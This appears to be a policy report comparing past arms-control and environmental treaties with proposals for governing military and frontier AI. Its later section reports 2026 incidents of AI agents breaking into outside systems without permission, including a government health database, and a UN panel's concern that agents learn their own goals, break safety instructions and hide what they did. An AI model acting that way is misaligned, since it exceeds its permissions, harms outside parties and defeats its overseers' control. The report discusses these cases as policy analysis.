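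Governments have nevertheless signed many agreements with no formal checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. This shows only that states accept such rules, and their record of complying with them is mixed. The CNAS report *AI and Arms Control* finds that the ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked remarkably well, while limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities did not last.

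States may be able to verify an agreement without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself, for example with satellites. Inspectors can also miss violations. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that early nuclear safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, although every programme involving such sites was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon.

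The deterrence condition helps explain why some unverified rules last. Even a small chance of detection is enough to deter a state that gains almost nothing by breaking a rule. Armies gain little from blinding soldiers, for example, because they have many other ways to disable them, but a navy that is losing a war may gain a lot by sinking merchant ships without warning.

By this standard, a rule to keep one nuclear warning channel independent of AI could last without inspection, because a government that broke it would mainly endanger itself. A rule that people must approve every drone strike is much more fragile. An army has little reason to break it while its radio links work, but once an enemy starts jamming those links, obeying the rule could deprive the army's drones of most of their value.

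Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think states could ban some military uses of AI if it were clear which uses were banned and each state could verify that the others complied. Requiring verification seems too strict for a rule like the one on nuclear warnings, but reasonable for one on drone strikes.

States sometimes choose light monitoring deliberately. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman finds that political uncertainty, from a change of leader for example, can lead rivals who had relied on informal understandings to replace them with lightly monitored agreements. Rivals who had expected deception are more likely to choose intensive verification. If this pattern holds, the spoken understanding between Trump and Xi could become a written agreement when one of them leaves office, though probably with few checks.

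The amount of checking should also depend on how much harm a small violation could do. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few secret weapons would change the balance of power less. Similarly, an army that skipped approval for 1% of its drone strikes would gain little over its rival, even though some of those strikes might kill the wrong people, so inspectors could reasonably aim to detect violations only once they reach 5% of strikes. But a single hidden system for launching nuclear weapons automatically could be catastrophic, and no sample of past strikes would reveal it.

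## What earlier agreements on technology show

Governments have often agreed to limit dangerous technologies, with inspectors and without them. An earlier agreement is a good guide to a new one if the two are alike in four respects:

- Military value. Armies give up a weapon they hardly need more easily than one they expect to win with.
- Ease of telling permitted from forbidden. A soldier can recognise a landmine, but two identical drones may run different software.
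- Way of checking. Methods that work for plutonium may not work for software.
- Participation. A ban changes little if the countries that make the technology stay out.

The best precedent depends on the proposed rule. A promise to warn a rival about a runaway AI agent resembles a hotline agreement, while a ban on drones that seek out and attack people is more like the ban on landmines.

### Agreements to prevent accidents

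The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when urgent messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. The official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) shows that both had proposed a fast link earlier that year, as part of much larger disarmament plans. The Soviet Union would not separate the link from the rest of its plan. In December, the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures one at a time, and the two countries signed the memorandum on 20 June 1963.

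The hotline used teleprinters, not telephones, and each government wrote in its own language. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. During the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States used the hotline to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. According to War on the Rocks, President Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. Nobody can prove that the hotline prevented a war, but it was cheap and neither side had anything to gain by breaking it.

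The Incidents at Sea agreement went further and set rules for behaviour. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships had bumped into each other, and their aircraft had made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the two countries signed the agreement on 25 May 1972. Crews must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, shine lights at their bridges or interfere with their formations, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two navies also meet every year to review incidents.

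These meetings continued even when relations were very bad. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes the May 1980 review, held a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States had just complained of a series of incidents around one of its ships in the Barents Sea, and American officials considered postponing the meeting. A legal adviser pointed out that the meeting was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish hospitality, and the Soviet officers kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

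In 1983, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Two years later, Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s, but this was his impression of his own navy's work, not an independent count.

The US and Russian navies have never agreed on how close their ships and aircraft may come to each other. Moscow wanted fixed distances, while the US Navy preferred general rules of good conduct, the U.S. Naval Institute explains. In February 2017, a Russian jet flew within 200 yards of an American destroyer at more than 500 knots. The two sides still met that July to discuss violations. They met again in 2021, after the pandemic prevented a 2020 meeting, according to Defense Mirror's *U S Russian Navies Discuss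 Air Naval Interceptions* (2021).

This is a good precedent for uncrewed ships and aircraft. A reckless pass has little military value, the other side can film it, and both main navies took part. Two rivals could agree on a minimum distance for their drones, and on a signal to show that nobody is aboard, without inspecting any software. The precedent is much less useful for targeting software in a headquarters, because no rival can film an officer approving a list of targets.

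### Nuclear inspections and nuclear limits

Ireland proposed at the UN in 1958 that states stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, provided they pursued disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any, and in return they could use civilian nuclear technology.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check this promise mainly by keeping accounts of nuclear material. They measure the uranium and plutonium at declared sites and check whether enough is missing to make a bomb. For plutonium, the agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms. The method works because plutonium is hard to make, whereas anyone who obtains a piece of software can copy it for almost nothing.

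International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s, but its secret weapons programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places, but accepting it is voluntary. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that the plutonium figures were inconsistent. The country announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, while India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

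Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit their spread, but many governments also had American protection or decided that a bomb would cost too much.

Agreements that limit the superpowers' own arsenals have done worse in recent years. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. It had already left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.

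New START, the last of these agreements, took effect in 2011. It limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so keeping its limits legally binding would have required a new treaty.

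War on the Rocks links the lack of interest in new limits partly to China's emergence as a third major nuclear power. The older agreements were still worth having. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, although the end of the Cold War would have reduced it anyway. However, good inspections could not save a treaty once one party no longer wanted it. This record suggests that verification alone would not be enough for AI agreements, though their supporters sometimes treat it as the only thing missing.

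### Biological and chemical weapons

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons each ban a whole class of weapon that most people find repugnant, but only the chemical convention has inspectors.

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, and the convention took effect in 1975 with the Soviet Union and the United States among its members. The Soviet Union then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to be civilian. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

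The United States renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little further use for biological ones. Soviet leaders evidently did see a use for them, so a ban is not safe just because one side considers the weapon useless.

Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. The United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. In December 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on strengthening the convention, including whether an international agency would be feasible, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

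The chemical weapons convention took much longer to negotiate, partly because governments insisted on inspections. The Soviet Union and its allies presented a draft in 1972, and the convention took effect in 1997. Inspectors have since confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. They could see that Libya, Russia and the United States still had weapons to destroy when the final deadline passed in April 2012. The United States did not finish until 2023.

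Undeclared weapons were a greater problem, because inspectors can confirm that a declared factory has been destroyed far more easily than they can show that no other factory exists. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 of its declared production facilities. Yet in September 2024, the head of the inspecting organisation still could not call Syria's declaration accurate and complete. The UN General Assembly has condemned chemical attacks carried out since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom, and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in Russia.

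The Biological Weapons Convention is probably the closest match for military AI in how hard it is to check compliance, because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or anthrax. It is a poor match in military value, because nearly all armies want AI, while most do not want biological weapons, which are hard to aim and may infect the army that releases them.

### Blinding lasers: a ban before wide use

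The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the closest case of states banning a new weapon before armies used it widely. It belongs to the Conventional Weapons Convention, under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, and lasers, like AI, have both civilian and military uses. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), a law article, calls the protocol the first ban in more than 100 years on a specific weapon before its large-scale deployment.

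*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes the negotiations from inside the ICRC, which campaigned for the ban. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few interested states objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the injuries and the law. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

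In 1995, two products changed the debate on blinding lasers because governments could no longer dismiss the danger as remote. The Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, promising in a leaflet that it would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. In the United States, a manufacturer was about to produce an army laser that fitted on a rifle and could blind people up to a kilometre away.

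At the preparatory meeting that January, only the United States opposed a protocol outright. Its delegate argued that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, as Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of the American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in support of a ban. The secretary announced on 1 September that the United States would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently. States adopted the protocol on 13 October. By then, the US army had orders to stop work on the rifle laser.

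Much of the bargaining was about how to keep range-finders and targeting lasers legal, since armies already used them and they can blind by accident. The American draft prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind. France took this to mean lasers designed only to blind, while the United States said it also covered lasers with blinding as one of several functions. Delegates wrote the American interpretation into the text at the ICRC's urging.

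Several delegations negotiating the protocol on blinding laser weapons also wanted to define blindness with a number, so that there would be a fixed standard for deciding whether someone had violated it. They insisted on the usual eye-chart measurement although a specialist explained that it suited cataracts and was irrelevant to the damage a laser does to the retina. The final text combines the figure with a description. The drafts on autonomous weapons contain no numerical limits on time or area, so even a crude limit might be an improvement.

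The protocol bans the use and transfer of these lasers but not their production. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The omission seems to have done little harm, since no member is confirmed to have used a prohibited laser.

The comparison between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons fails in several ways. Armies gave up little when they accepted the laser ban, but a ban on drones that pick their own targets could mean giving up a great deal in a war with heavy jamming. Violations of the laser ban are also easier to detect, because blinding lasers leave recognisable injuries. And it is too late to ban autonomous weapons before anyone has them, since ships' missile-defence guns and some loitering munitions already fit the expert group's description.

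The two texts also use different tests. The laser protocol depends on what a weapon was designed to do, while the expert group's description depends on what a system can do. Many ordinary range-finders can blind someone, so the armies that relied on them would probably have rejected a ban based on capability. A capability test is easier to accept in the expert group's text because it only describes the weapons and does not prohibit them. If negotiators later attach a ban to that text, they may face the same demands for exceptions.

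### Landmines: a ban without the major powers

The conference that banned blinding lasers had met mainly to tighten the convention's rules on landmines, but SIPRI records that it did not finish that task. When talks resumed in 1996, the parties agreed on stricter rules that still allowed armies to use anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them. Many governments thought these rules were too weak.

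That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the first draft, and states finished the text in Oslo in September 1997. They could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block the result. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean border, and stayed out when the others refused. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the treaty in December. It took effect on 1 March 1999.

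China, India, Pakistan and Russia also stayed out. Even so, the treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost ended. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though clearance work and the end of several wars also helped.

Casualties have since risen again. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Myanmar and Syria, which are not members, accounted for about half of these casualties, based on figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

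In 2025, five members of the Ottawa Mine Ban Convention became the first to give notice that they would leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Finland's president had said that his country would stockpile mines but not use them in peacetime, according to Fakti.bg's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* (2026).

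Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A member can normally withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead, which Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including some that drones can drop. The drafters wrote the withdrawal rule to stop members from leaving when the ban mattered most, but it did not restrain a government fighting an invasion.

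The treaty still has 162 member countries, and three joined recently. But the countries that left all feel threatened by Russia, which never accepted the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness if Russia did not join.

Violations of the mine ban are also easier to detect than violations of a treaty on autonomous weapons would be. A freshly laid anti-personnel mine on a member's territory is good evidence that somebody broke the rules, while a crashed drone is much weaker evidence.

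### The Montreal Protocol on ozone

The Montreal Protocol, the most successful of these agreements, does not cover weapons. In the 1970s, chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed international limits in 1983. States adopted the protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989.

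Members of the Montreal Protocol at first promised only to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases. They could tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a vote, without ratifying the treaty again, and they soon agreed to a complete phase-out. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and since the early 1990s a fund has helped poorer countries pay for alternatives. Every UN member has now joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals.

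Governments report their own production, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018, researchers found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements from monitoring stations in Japan and South Korea showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell.

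Military AI has none of these advantages. Software leaves no trace in the atmosphere, and armies have no harmless substitute for it. Countries could also give up CFCs without fearing that a rival who kept them would gain a military advantage. The voting procedure would be easier to adapt. States could use a similar one to update technical standards for testing AI weapons, although few armies would let other governments tighten their obligations by a majority vote.

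### The agreements compared

In the table, the start year is when a government first formally proposed the agreement's central idea to other governments. For the hotline this is 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a fast link between leaders. The Soviet Union's 1954 proposal is not counted because it was for more general safeguards against surprise attack. For landmines the start year is 1994, when President Bill Clinton called at the UN for their eventual elimination. Other start years would also be reasonable. For example, counting from Canada's invitation in 1996 would cut the time for the mine ban from five years to less than three.

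| Agreement | From proposal to entry into force | Did the main producers or powers join? | Verification | Known or alleged violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1962–1963 (1 year) | Yes | None needed | None known |
| Incidents at Sea | 1968–1972 (4 years) | Yes | Each navy's own records, reviewed yearly | Repeated dangerous passes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958–1970 (12 years) | Mostly; China and France only in 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never | Inspections | Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
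| Biological weapons | 1968–1975 (7 years) | Yes | None | Huge Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | 1972–1997 (25 years) | Yes | Inspections | Syrian attacks and incomplete declaration, among others |
| Blinding lasers | 1986–1998 (12 years) | Yes, though the United States only in 2009 | None | None confirmed |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1994–1999 (5 years) | No | Members' own reports; fact-finding missions possible | Ukraine's production and use, among others |
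| Ozone | 1983–1989 (6 years) | Yes | Members' own reports; air measurements | CFC-11 production in China, among others |

The number of known violations is a poor measure of an agreement's success. The chemical convention has more known violations than the laser protocol partly because it has inspectors who look for them. For many years, a count of known violations would have left out the Soviet biological programme.

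### For and against the nuclear analogy

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so and found that an agency modelled on the IAEA was one of the most discussed ideas.

Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons for using the nuclear precedent. They think that military AI could be about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, that no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and that AI researchers already know ideas such as deterrence. The second reason is the strongest. The comparison of dangers is plausible for AI in nuclear command but much less so for software that ranks targets. Researchers' familiarity with nuclear ideas explains why the analogy is popular but is not evidence that military AI resembles nuclear weapons.

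Hatz defends the analogy differently, arguing that it can be useful even where the technologies differ, because people can also learn from failures. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and that rivals will reject AI proposals that do the same. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

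In another work in the review, Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the wartime American bomb project despite its strict security. He therefore rejects plans to postpone AI safety research until a leading team is close to building a very powerful system, because rivals would probably be close behind and leave the team little time for that research.

Critics point to three main differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and Fujimoto and Benz accept them. Governments built nuclear weapons, but private companies lead AI development. Nuclear weapons require large physical facilities, while AI is digital. AI also changes so quickly that a negotiated limit could be out of date before it took effect. Other critics in Hatz's review add that AI has many civilian uses, that nothing like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger, and that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing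 its rules.

These objections are strong against copying nuclear inspections, which depend on counting material that is hard to make. They are much weaker against copying the hotline or the Incidents at Sea agreement, since neither requires anyone to examine the technology. Anyone who cites the nuclear precedent should specify which agreement they mean. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures as another Cold War tool.

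### Common features of the agreements that lasted

States mostly kept these agreements when breaking them would have gained them little. Neither superpower could win a war by cutting the hotline or shining a light at the other's ships, and manufacturers found replacements for CFCs. No member left the mine ban for more than 25 years, and those that then left had come to believe mines would help them survive an attack.

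The rules that lasted were also usually narrow. Pilots know what counts as a simulated attack, and the laser protocol lets armies keep their range-finders. Regular meetings or votes let members deal with new problems without reopening the whole agreement, as the two navies did with harassment at sea.

None of these features guarantees success. The ban on biological weapons had a simple rule and included the main powers, but the Soviet Union violated it for years. New START failed despite its inspections. Inspections are also not always necessary, since states have complied with the laser protocol without them.

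Eight agreements are also too few to establish what causes an agreement to last. The features tend to occur together, so nobody can separate their effects. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, was narrow and covered a weapon of low military value, and most armies might never have bought the lasers even without it. The table includes only agreements that took effect, so it omits the Baruch Plan and proposals that never reached a vote. Some of these may have had the same features as the successes.

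The choice of cases can also decide the conclusion. Someone who studied only the hotline, the laser protocol and the Montreal Protocol would expect an agreement on military AI to work. Studying only the biological convention, New START and the recent withdrawals from the mine ban would lead them to expect it to fail.

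## Agreements on other severe AI risks

The Montreal Protocol limited harm that companies in one country could cause everywhere else. Civilian AI creates some similar risks, because the failures of a model trained in California can harm people in Sydney or Nairobi. Most problems with AI don't need a treaty, however. If a hospital's software misreads scans, the national regulator can take it off the market.

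A risk is disruptive enough to need international rules if it meets three conditions:

1. The harm crosses borders.
2. The harm is large or hard to reverse.
3. No state can prevent it alone.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a Canadian think tank, sorts AI risks in a similar way. It rates their scope, from one person to the whole world, and their severity, from harm that people can adapt to, up to death or irrecoverable damage. The condition about acting alone excludes global problems that each country can remedy itself. AI might put people out of work in every country at once, but each government could still pay benefits and retrain its own workers.

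The test's three conditions cover the kind of harm, not its likelihood. A far-fetched disaster could meet all three, so governments also need evidence that the danger is real.

### Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Suppose a terrorist group downloads a foreign company's model and uses it to make a contagious virus. The virus would cross borders, and nobody could recall it. The government of the country where the group lives could police its own laboratories but could not make the foreign company add safeguards. AI help with making biological weapons therefore meets all three conditions.

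The evidence on likelihood is weaker. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review written by more than 100 experts and published in February, notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those test results are a good reason for caution, but they do not show that a novice would succeed, because a novice would still need materials and laboratory skill.

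Cyberattacks cross borders easily, and no state can stop every attacker abroad. The damage depends on the target. Locking an office's files is a nuisance, but cutting power to hospitals for a week could kill people. In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories entered outside computer systems without permission. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that one of them, an OpenAI agent, accessed an Australian government database of health statistics. Agents can evidently break into networks in other countries, though none of these intrusions is known to have caused harm as severe as a week-long power cut to hospitals.

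The same incidents are the main evidence on loss of control. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 independent experts, uses this term for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its study of the break-in at Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three factors had come together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

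The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. This dispute affects whether loss of control needs international rules. If careless security caused the incidents of 2026, the United States could prevent most such incidents by regulating its own companies. If agents can learn to get round the safeguards of careful companies too, one country's law will not be enough, because a dangerous system could come from anywhere. The incidents fit both explanations. Even if careless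 security was the cause, Australia cannot inspect an American laboratory, so it depends on either American law or an international agreement.

### What the incidents changed in diplomacy

The intrusions turned loss of control from a subject for specialists into one for heads of government. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed a statement that Finland and Norway had organised. The text, on the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) page, refers to AI systems that had recently gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The leaders asked for three things:

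- Companies should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes agreed thresholds of capability.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency inside the UN. But he wanted to keep other options open so that governments would not reject the idea merely because of the UN's role, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays Politico's reporting. The leaders did not ask anyone to slow down research. Their statement sets no thresholds and creates no agency, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call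 for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Britain, China, France and the United States were not among the first signatories.

Two days later, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). That week, China and the United States agreed to set up their incident channel.

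France gathered a smaller group on 9 November for the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but did not sign. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when they go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that a public directory would contain non-sensitive test results. The call is more specific than the September statement, but the French government announced no timetable or penalties.

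### What existing agreements require

Several other agreements and bodies deal with civilian AI, but very few of them require governments to do anything:

| Agreement or body | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | States that ratify it must make sure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must address the risks from private companies' use |
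| UN scientific panel | The panel must publish a report every year; governments need not act on it |
| UN global dialogue on AI governance | The UN must hold the meetings; those who attend need not agree on anything |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Nothing; it reviews evidence |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Companies and states have promised tests, warnings and ways to shut systems down, with no legal duty |

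The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention to non-member countries. The convention is the only treaty in the table, but it would do little about the three severe risks. It lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence entirely, so it would not cover the software that labelled a farm lorry as a rocket launcher. It also leaves out most research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover an agent that escapes from a test and enters a health database, though a government could dispute this.

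The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the global dialogue without a vote in August 2025. When it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States requested a vote. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and AP (2026) reports that Ukraine did so because one of the 40 experts was Russian.

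Representatives of 170 countries attended the first global dialogue in Geneva in July. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reproduces a UN summary of over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building countries' own AI skills and resources first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments may therefore not see an agreement about catastrophic risks as a priority unless it also gives them access to the technology.

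The New Delhi declaration had the most support of any recent statement, with endorsements from China, the United States, 84 other countries and two international organisations. But it contains no concrete commitments, according to AFP's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The Paris call has real content, but only six states support it. An agreement with both real content and broad support would require the two leading AI powers to accept terms that neither has accepted so far.

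### Red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio, presented it at the UN. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never use it for, and to enforce those limits. The organisers' examples included AI controlling nuclear weapons and AI systems copying themselves without permission. Governments have not agreed on such a list.

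Red lines are attractive because states can accept a short list of prohibitions without settling every other question about AI. Speaking to the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

The clearest bans often add the least to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop these weapons, with or without AI. A new ban would help only if it also required companies to take steps such as refusing certain requests and testing whether the refusals work. Negotiators would then have to decide which answers count as help with a weapon. A student and a terrorist might ask the same question about how a virus spreads, so negotiators would need a definition that testers could apply to thousands of real questions.

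### A framework convention

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with a general treaty on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future. States would then add protocols on particular subjects, possibly including military AI. The most urgent protocol would cover public safety and divide AI into four levels:

- Low-risk AI would need no international regulation.
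- Higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards.
- Developers could build and run very high-risk AI only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

A council would make the political decisions, scientists would advise it, and an agency would monitor compliance. A core group of states could start the protocol, but it would eventually have to cover every state.

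Governments have used this method before, with mixed results. They agreed on a general ozone convention in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol two years later. They agreed on a general climate convention in 1992, but global emissions kept rising for decades. A framework lets states sign the easy part first, and some may never sign the rest. Here the rest includes the joint laboratory, which would require the United States and China to give up separate control of their most valuable systems. Licences for higher-risk AI seem much more achievable, because a country could issue them itself under shared standards.

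### Limits on training

A stricter proposal would limit how powerful new models can be. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of AI far more capable than humans. It would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 20 times as many. The agreement would therefore stop companies from training new models at close to today's scale.

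Inspectors would check compliance with the cap by monitoring large data centres, although some of the tools are still years away. The main weakness is that a fixed cap becomes less strict as methods improve. For example, if researchers cut the calculations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, developers would need only 1/27 as many after three years. A model trained within the cap could then match one that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ calculations today, more than GPT-4 took.

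States could lower the cap every year, but each cut would bring smaller companies and universities under the rules. The researchers therefore propose restricting some AI research as well, which would slow the improvement in methods. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people working on an idea than a large data centre. Governments would also have to give up medical and economic benefits to avoid a danger that many of them consider unproven. This proposal is the least likely to be adopted soon, although it would do the most to prevent loss of control if states kept to it.

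### Pacing the laboratories

Some of the calls in 2026 to slow development came from inside the industry. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning publicly that AI could kill everybody. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordination between companies on how fast to advance, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Altman then told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

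Evaluators inside a laboratory could notice problems before a model's release, and companies can let evaluators in without waiting for a treaty. But evaluators who cannot stop a training run can only advise the company, which may lose customers if it follows their advice while its rivals carry on. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call. Companies that agree with competitors to delay products may also break competition law. To make pacing reliable, governments would have to give evaluators legal powers and allow companies to coordinate.

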